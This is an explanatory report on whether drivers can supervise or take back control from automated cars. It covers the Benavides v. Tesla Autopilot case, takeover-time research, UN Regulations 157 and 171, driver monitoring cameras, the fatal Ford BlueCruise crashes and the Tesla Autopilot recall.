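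According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot's cruise control limited McGee's car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph, while the car kept steering. Autopilot stayed engaged with the pedal pressed down by as much as 20 percent, and he never pressed it further.

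McGee's foot on the accelerator also stopped the cruise control from braking. After six seconds of this, the car displays a visual alert that cruise control will not brake. According to the car's timestamps, McGee received this alert 66 seconds before the crash. The parties agree that Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, with another visual alert, and that no cause was recorded. They disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate safety system. Neither that system nor the forward collision warning activated, although both could operate at up to 90 mph.

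So for about a minute the car steered itself while the driver controlled the speed, and cruise control could not brake. McGee testified that he thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle. If he still believed this with his foot on the accelerator, he was mistaken about the mode, and the car's main warning had been a message on a screen a minute earlier.

The evidence for this reading is suggestive but not conclusive. McGee also said he knew the car could not stop in all circumstances and that watching the road was his job. He told the emergency operator he had not been looking. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do, but conceded that she had no study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Drivers without Autopilot also look for dropped phones, and other drivers have run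 the same stop sign.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues instead that McGee was driving the car himself, with his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, and that no car in existence would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator and so telling it to "go". The argument is persuasive about the speed, which McGee chose, but less so about the steering, which the car was still doing by the court's account. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that the system failed to respond when it detected the end of the road, regardless of how McGee was driving.

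Regulation 157 would have treated the same inputs differently. When a driver holds the wheel and overrides with the accelerator, the whole system switches off, including steering, and a warning sounds. The regulation did not exist in 2019 and has never covered Level 2 systems or roads like this one, so the comparison is only about design. Under its rule, a driver is less likely to think the car is still doing part of the driving. But it might not have saved anyone here. A warning might have made McGee look up, or the car might have left the road while he was still feeling for his phone. For Level 2 systems, Regulation 171 still allows the combination he was using.

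### The verdict and the missing log

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, and Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, gives McGee's share as 67 percent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

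Much of the trial concerned the car's own record of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that just after the impact, the car automatically uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably later deleted the copy on the servers too. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data.

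About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data but told him it was corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, which could have started an update and overwritten the evidence. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was already advising the plaintiffs, strongly opposed this. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data, and he found it within minutes in a forensic copy of the unit's contents. Tesla later said in court that it had the snapshot on its servers all along.

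The plaintiffs called this deliberate, while Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data. Tesla argues that the dispute was irrelevant to the crash and prejudiced the jury against it.

Each side thought the recovered data helped its case. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A warning at first detection would have given McGee, who was reaching for the floor, very little time. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car on a dry road, since it needs around 50 metres to stop from that speed, about the same as the 170 feet available. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away if he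 had been looking.

Tesla replies that detecting an object doesn't mean the car can brake for it. It says the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features and could not brake or steer. It also says its emergency braking, like that of other cars in 2019, reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in its own lane, because braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms. If that is right, the car might not have stopped for the Tahoe even if McGee had taken his foot off the accelerator and restored the 45 mph limit. He would then have been mistaken about much more than the functions he switched off by pressing the accelerator.

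In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states support the appeal and have asked the court at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

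Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares a newer crash with *Benavides*. A reader, Nkozi Knight, objects in a comment that the driver in the newer case reportedly pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph on a residential street. If the vehicle data are accurate, Knight argues, that driver cannot shift the main blame to the car. The distinction seems sound, because a driver who floors the accelerator can hardly believe that the car is choosing its speed, whereas one who presses it lightly and steadily could much more easily misjudge what the automation is still doing.

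## How long does a person need to take back control?

A driver who grabs the wheel on her own initiative decides when to do it, but a Level 3 car may issue a takeover request while she is watching a film. Whether she can take over safely depends on how her takeover time, which ends with her first deliberate input, compares with the time budget. If she takes over three seconds into a seven-second budget, she has four seconds left to deal with whatever prompted the request.

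### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose the commuter's car approaches roadworks that are missing from its map and sounds a chime. She has to notice the chime over the soundtrack of her film, put down whatever she is holding and look up. Then she has to work out which lane is closing, who is beside her and how fast the lorry behind is approaching. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and acts. Afterwards, she still has to keep the car steady in its lane at a sensible speed until she is driving normally again. The steps overlap, so her hand may reach the wheel while her eyes are still on the film.

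Experimenters can time several of these steps separately, including when the driver's eyes reach the road and when the hands reach the wheel. Many measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10 percent of its travel. Others use different criteria, such as a button press, so their results are not strictly comparable. Moving the arms can take longer than perceiving and processing the signal, as it did in an experiment cited by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

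The measured takeover time ends before the driver has steadied the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites two studies in which drivers found it almost impossible to steady the car in some situations. The researchers in those two studies recommended that the car stop by itself in those situations, without asking the driver to take over.

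### Two seconds or twenty-six

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers sat in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph while they read a newspaper or monitored the system. The simulator prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A car at 70 mph travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

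The slowest driver may have been able to react faster. Nothing was in the way, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. The experiment is good evidence of how people respond when a request to take over isn't urgent, but it does not measure how fast they could respond.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. They used 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is the average for a group of people under one set of conditions, though later papers often describe them as 520 takeovers. Individual times varied more widely than that range suggests. Times also tended to vary more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82.

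The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues report an earlier tally by Eriksson and Stanton, in which takeover times averaged 1.14 seconds for time budgets of three seconds, 2.05 for four, 2.69 for six and 3.04 for seven. A regulator therefore can't choose a suitable budget from the average takeover time alone, because the budget partly determines that average.

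Drivers on real roads have been faster. In their review, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But these takeovers happened during tests of prototypes in California. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) point out in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that the safety drivers in such cars are trained and supposed to be alert. Their times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take control.

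### What slows people down

The table gives the average effects that Zhang and colleagues found when they compared conditions within the same studies. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
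| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

What a driver is holding seems to affect her takeover time more than what she is looking at. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted screen could be safer. A takeover request pauses a film on the car's display, but not one on the driver's phone.

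The effect of practice suggests that many experiments underestimate how long drivers need to take back control. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so participants could practise, whereas a commuter's first real request to take over may come months after she bought the car.

Dense traffic gives a driver more to look at before acting. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Mental load may affect how well people drive more than how soon they act. Age had no consistent effect across the 129 studies, perhaps because older drivers choose to take over promptly, even though they are slower in simple reaction tests.

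The evidence on sleep is the most limited. People who close their eyes because an experimenter asks them to are not asleep, and de Winter and colleagues calculate that a typical session lasted about 51 minutes including practice, which leaves little time to become drowsy. In *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) conclude that automated driving probably makes people drowsy. Drowsiness impairs both their driving after a takeover and their judgement of whether they are fit to drive. A second task may help keep them alert, so the film that delays the commuter's response could also keep her awake.

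### How much road is left

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers about 194 metres in a seven-second budget. At 130 km/h it travels 36.1 metres per second and covers about 361 metres in ten seconds.

The review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment with a ten-second budget in which the median takeover time was 3.5 seconds and the longest was 6.7 seconds. The table applies these two times, and the longest time from Eriksson and Stanton, to both budgets, on the assumption that the car holds its speed until the driver acts.

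| Driver | Takeover time | Left of 7 s at 100 km/h | Left of 10 s at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 s | 3.5 s, 97 m | 6.5 s, 235 m |
| Slow | 6.7 s | 0.3 s, 8 m | 3.3 s, 119 m |
| Slowest unhurried driver | 25.7 s | Nothing; 519 m too late | Nothing; 567 m too late |

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane at the point the automated car would reach when the time budget runs out, and the driver brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s². From 100 km/h, stopping takes about 48 metres. The median driver stops easily, but the slow driver hits the stationary car at about 90 km/h. From 130 km/h, stopping takes about 81 metres, and the slow driver has 119, which is enough. The table somewhat overstates how badly slow drivers do, because people respond faster when they have less time, but it still shows that a driver can take over within the budget and crash.

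### Quick but badly done

Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since it usually occurs in an urgent situation. A driver who stamps on the brake after one second may not have seen the lorry close behind her. In several of their studies, drivers responded quickly but braked or steered hard when they had little time to take over or a high mental load.

The seven-second budget that many researchers use goes back to a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. Drivers given five seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 for those given seven. Gold and colleagues still recommended at least seven seconds, and noted that even then drivers had a poor grasp of what was happening around them.

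In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how drivers used what they call the takeover buffer, the time left after a driver has taken over. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h. Each time, they had seven seconds before the car would reach a crash blocking the lane, and they had to pull out, pass it and return to their lane. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand.

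Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, although it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Drivers performed best and were most satisfied when they had five or six seconds left after taking over.

Everyone in that experiment had a seven-second budget, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had taken over within about two. They may have done well because they had more time, or because they were more capable drivers facing an easier situation. The experiment also could not show whether eight seconds would have been better still.

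### A budget for each driver

Since takeover times differ so much, the car could predict how long a driver will need in the current traffic and use that to decide when to request a takeover. Liang and colleagues derived a rule from how much time the drivers in their study said they would have liked. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to take five would get 10.30.

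The rule has a step that gives some slower people less time than faster ones. Someone with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, but someone with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40 seconds. A smoother formula could easily fix this.

The researchers tested the rule only by calculation afterwards, so no participant drove with it. It came 13 percent closer to the drivers' preferred time budgets than a fixed seven seconds did. But drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have come closer too. We can therefore learn little from this test about the value of adapting the budget to each person.

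More time can also do harm. In their review, Liang and colleagues argue that a driver who gets a request to take over long before she can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm. They expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows and then gradually get worse, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. The best time budget may also vary a great deal, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

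A car cannot warn its driver about a problem before it detects or predicts it. de Winter and colleagues calculate that a seven-second warning at 120 km/h requires the car to detect the problem 233 metres ahead, and they doubt that its sensors can do this reliably. For a motorway exit or known roadworks, the car can use a map instead, and they see no reason why it should not give 20 seconds or more. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, limits adaptive time budgets to situations that the car can foresee. Liang argues that the car itself must respond if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly.

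### The ten-second rule

Regulation 157 does not set a single time by which every driver must have taken over. It sets a minimum wait before the car gives up on her:

- At the start, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally may not stop.
- After four seconds at the latest, the warning escalates. Unless the car is stationary, it must now include something she can feel.
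- After ten seconds at the earliest, if she has not taken over, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², apart from very brief jolts to rouse her.
- Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car will not move again without manual input, and she cannot reactivate the system until she has restarted the car.

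She can take over at any point in this sequence, even during the manoeuvre, for example by taking hold of the wheel while the driver monitoring system confirms that she is attentive.

The car must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If a lane change would be too dangerous, the car stops in its own lane.

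When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to complete the whole manoeuvre before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The request must come at least 524 metres before the event, or 687 metres if the car brakes at 2 m/s².

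When something unexpected happens, the car asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, with two exceptions. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, such as a burst tyre, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and may brake harder. The United Nations regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its other requirements in this state, but the system must still aim to enable a safe handover. If a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving, without waiting for the driver.

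This differs from the usual experiment, in which an obstacle lies seven seconds ahead and only the driver can avoid it. de Winter and colleagues ask why a car that can detect an obstacle that far ahead should hand a potentially lethal situation to a human instead of braking. Their position is close to Regulation 157, which requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself at any speed up to its operating maximum.

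The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car issues a takeover request if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. To count as available, she must have met at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberately moving her head, within the last 30 seconds. If she falls asleep, the car could take up to 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warn her for another 15 and then wait 10 more before it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h it would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The automation keeps driving throughout, but if a severe failure occurred in that time, the driver would be asleep when she needed to take over.

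### Does the rule protect the slowest drivers?

de Winter and colleagues object that simulator averages are not reassuring. If most people take over in one to four seconds, a seven-second budget will usually prevent a crash, but some drivers respond far more slowly and will still crash. Researchers like budgets of five to seven seconds, they suggest, partly because these produce tidy data. With less time, too many participants crash. With more, their responses become long and varied.

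The objection is largely right about what the experiments can show. Zhang and colleagues concede that their analysis is unsuitable for estimating crashes or deciding which time budget is safe. The averages also leave out people who never responded. The Delft experiment recorded no crashes in 513 takeovers, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, that excludes only crash rates above about one in 170. Even this figure assumes that the 513 takeovers were independent, when they came from only 57 drivers. The experiment could easily have missed a crash rate of one in a thousand, which would be serious on the road.

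The reply is that the minimal risk manoeuvre exists for these people, and that no fixed time budget, however long, could protect them as well. Suppose the driver who needed 25.7 seconds is in a car approved under Regulation 157, travelling at 130 km/h. If the car starts braking at 4 m/s² after ten seconds, it stops after 19. It has then been stationary for more than six seconds, with its hazard lights flashing, when she reaches for the wheel. Her slowness has not caused the car to hit anything, though she may be in an unpleasant place, particularly if it stopped in its own lane.

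The manoeuvre works well for a driver who responds late or not at all, but it does less for one who responds too soon, because once she takes over, the system is off and can no longer perform it. The attentiveness check can show that her eyes are on the road, but not that she has understood what she sees.

Like any safe-state rule, the manoeuvre also depends on the car first recognising the problem. Humans initiated three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements of prototype cars that de Winter and colleagues cite. Those humans were watching the road, and some may have stepped in needlessly, but someone watching a film would not have stepped in at all. A car may also notice the problem too late. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* measured takeover requests that came only about half a second before the car left its lane.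 That is less than the shortest group average takeover time in the 129 studies.

Huysamen and colleagues conclude that ten seconds is probably enough for an alert driver with free hands, but recommend at least 15 seconds if the driver may be holding a device. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, likewise find that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding task, but not necessarily in a complex scene or after a deeply distracting task. They add that researchers have not agreed on a safe threshold.

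Allowing more time for the handover does little to help a driver who takes over too soon, because she does not use the extra time. Huysamen and colleagues therefore recommend that the car keep monitoring and supporting her after the handover until she understands the situation and has full control of steering and speed. Regulation 157 makes even a gradual withdrawal of steering support optional.

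## Can a supervising driver be relied on to step in?

A Level 3 car alerts its driver to take over, but a Level 2 car may fail without detecting that anything is wrong. If the commuter's driver assistance doesn't detect a stationary car in her lane, her car continues at the set speed. She has to notice, without a warning, both the obstacle and that her car isn't braking.

### The job that automation leaves over

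In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a job because they think people do it slowly or unreliably, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge expected people to do both badly.

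Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing changes. The evidence came from experiments in the 1940s, in which Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because someone who has only been watching has a poorer sense of what the machine is doing. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, which demand more skill. It can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. A car that steers itself might compensate for a slow puncture until it no longer can, whereas a driver who was steering would probably have felt the car pull to one side.

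Most drivers have no training in supervision and may have two seconds to respond, whereas Bainbridge's operators were trained professionals who may have minutes to respond to a fault in a chemical plant. But there is far more to look at on a busy motorway than on Mackworth's dial, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to drivers.

Later research mostly supports Bainbridge. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed this research for *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one experiment it cites, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simplified flight simulator while automation monitored the engines for faults. They missed more of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They monitored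 it well when that was their only task. The danger therefore seems greatest when the automation is good and the person has something else to do, as in a modern Level 2 car when the driver has a phone.

Studies of ordinary drivers support the same conclusion. The NTSB cites several in which people using Level 2 systems handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, than when driving manually. Some of the difference may be because drivers switch assistance on when the road is quiet, when they would have looked away more anyway.

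### Tempe, 2018

Supervision can fail even when someone is paid to do it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven by prototype software, with a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

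Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. American investigators blamed Vasquez's distraction and criticised Uber's oversight of its test drivers. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

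Vasquez had the same task as the driver of a Level 2 car, although Uber was developing a driverless system, not a Level 2 car for sale to the public. The car did not check that anyone was performing this task. Makers of Level 2 cars have since relied increasingly on automatic driver monitoring.

### How the car checks on its driver

The simplest way to monitor the driver uses the torque sensor in the steering or the touch sensor in the wheel rim. If the sensor detects no hand for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking, and a person can hold the wheel while reading a message.

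A driver-facing camera uses infrared lamps to light the driver's face without dazzling her, so it also works at night. Software locates the eyes and other facial features, works out which way the head is turned, and estimates gaze direction from the position of the pupil and the lamp's reflection on the eye. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. It can also estimate drowsiness from the eyelids, commonly by measuring the share of a minute during which they cover at least 80 percent of the pupil.

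Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways, shows how a car uses these estimates. NTSB describes the sequence in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

- After five seconds of looking anywhere but the windscreen, the driver gets an alert. It is only visual if she is looking at the instrument display, and otherwise includes a chime.
- If she ignores a visual alert for three more seconds, the chime follows.
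- If she still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 10 km/h or to a standstill.

A single glance at the windscreen lasting 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

### What Regulation 171 counts as attention

A car with a Level 2 system approved under Regulation 171 must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. UNECE treats her as visually disengaged when her gaze or head points away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer specifies those areas, which may include the mirrors but not the dashboard or instrument panel. She counts as engaged again once she has looked back for a "sufficient duration" of at least 0.2 seconds.

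The table shows how late each warning may come if the driver looks away and does not look back, and how far the car would travel by then at a steady 130 km/h. The rules apply above 10 km/h, and a manufacturer may warn sooner or skip stages.

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
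| 13 s | Tell her to resume unassisted steering, or steering and speed control, immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

The time limits for keeping hands off the wheel are looser. Under the original 2024 text, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after her hands have been off it for five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that she is not visually disengaged. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin to stop within ten more. If the car begins such a stop more than once, it must block the system for the rest of the drive.

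These limits are meant for a driver who does not respond at all, and in that case the stop is a useful backstop. They do little about an obstacle that appears in the first five seconds, before the car has to give any warning. A driver who looks up briefly every four seconds may never trigger the basic sequence. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, but does not specify how many are too many.

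### Looking at the road and thinking of something else

A camera can measure where a driver's eyes point, but the driver may be looking at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems detect physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Huysamen and colleagues found that technical limits prevented continuous and reliable monitoring of drowsiness, mental attention and other activities.

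The camera in the Mach-E was designed to detect only distraction. According to the NTSB, Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it works only when she is steering herself. It therefore cannot detect drowsiness while BlueCruise is steering, which is when a tired driver has the least to keep her awake.

Cameras can also register a driver as watching the road when the driver is looking at something in the same line of sight, such as a phone. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitoring.

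### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed several of these weaknesses. In both, a Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

The automation was unlikely to respond. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) explains that Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph or more, because false detections at long range could make it brake unnecessarily. NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph and notes that the owner's manual does not specifically mention it. Automatic emergency braking was a backup, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react in such conditions. The driver was therefore the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car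 on a fast road at night.

In San Antonio on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's monitoring system recorded where its driver looked during the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He had been following directions to a charging station. At almost 75 mph, the car travelled 53 metres during his longest look at the screen. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each brief look at the road reset its timer.

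A stricter rule might have caught this. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, a car must alert a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds during that time.

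In Philadelphia on 3 March, the Ford Mach-E was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. Its monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone. When investigators had another driver look at a phone in a similar position, the system consistently recorded him as watching the road.

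Alcohol had also impaired the Philadelphia driver, and cannabis may have made this worse. Better phone detection might not have saved anyone, since a drunk driver may respond poorly to an alert. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence about the monitoring, because the NTSB attributed that driver's failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation.

In both cases, the driver of a car just ahead of the Mach-E swerved round the stationary vehicles, but one of those drivers then lost control and hit a barrier. Someone watching the road evidently had time to respond, though perhaps barely enough.

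The NTSB finished its investigations in March 2026. It asked Ford to warn drivers about accumulated short glances, to distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and to require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, since drivers could switch it off and keep using the system. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The NTSB can only make recommendations, whereas the European Union has required a distraction warning system in all new cars since July 2026.

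Ford replied that investigators found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That is compatible with the board's criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system. NHTSA's own investigation, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es, moved to an engineering analysis in January 2025 and appears to still be open.

### A recall for two million Teslas

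NHTSA sorted 467 crashes in the Autopilot investigation it closed in 2024. In the largest group, 211 frontal collisions, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact, according to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing much of the driving but had a "weak driver engagement system".

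In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in the United States and updated their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Tesla enlarged the alerts and moved them higher on the screen in some models, and tightened its checks just after a driver switches Autopilot on and when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option that switches off cruise control as well as automated steering when a driver accidentally overrides the steering, so that the car slows down noticeably.

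Within about five months, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal collisions, and opened a follow-up investigation. In one test with the cabin camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in when the warnings began between the updated and older software. The override option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off at will.

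The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because the crash rate also depends on the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure the update's effect on crashes.

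Concern has since spread to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million cars, partly over whether the system fails to warn drivers when visibility is poor. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reported in September that NBC News had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that monitoring sometimes fails badly, but we can't infer from them how often. China has gone further on cameras. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars built there to add in-cabin driver monitoring (Hilotin, 2026, *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*).

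### Do alerts bring attention back?

Alerts usually get drivers to do what the car measures. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, lent 14 people a Tesla for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received almost 3,900 reminders. Most responded within about three seconds, and after the first week far fewer reminders escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often as the weeks went by. They had apparently learned to stop the reminders without supervising any better.

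The San Antonio driver received two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The car travelled about 270 metres after the second alert. That alert may have brought his eyes back to the road, but he spent most of the last five seconds looking at the screen again.

Drivers can also miss or misunderstand a warning. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes an early Ford trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison. When the system disengaged, 80 percent of participants missed critical warning cues, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* cites confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 reporting that some drivers stopped paying attention or did not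 respond to warnings to retake control. Ford says it then improved the graphics and messages and has found no sign of confusion since the launch. The trial is therefore weak evidence about cars on sale today, though the crashes show that better messages did not solve driver inattention.

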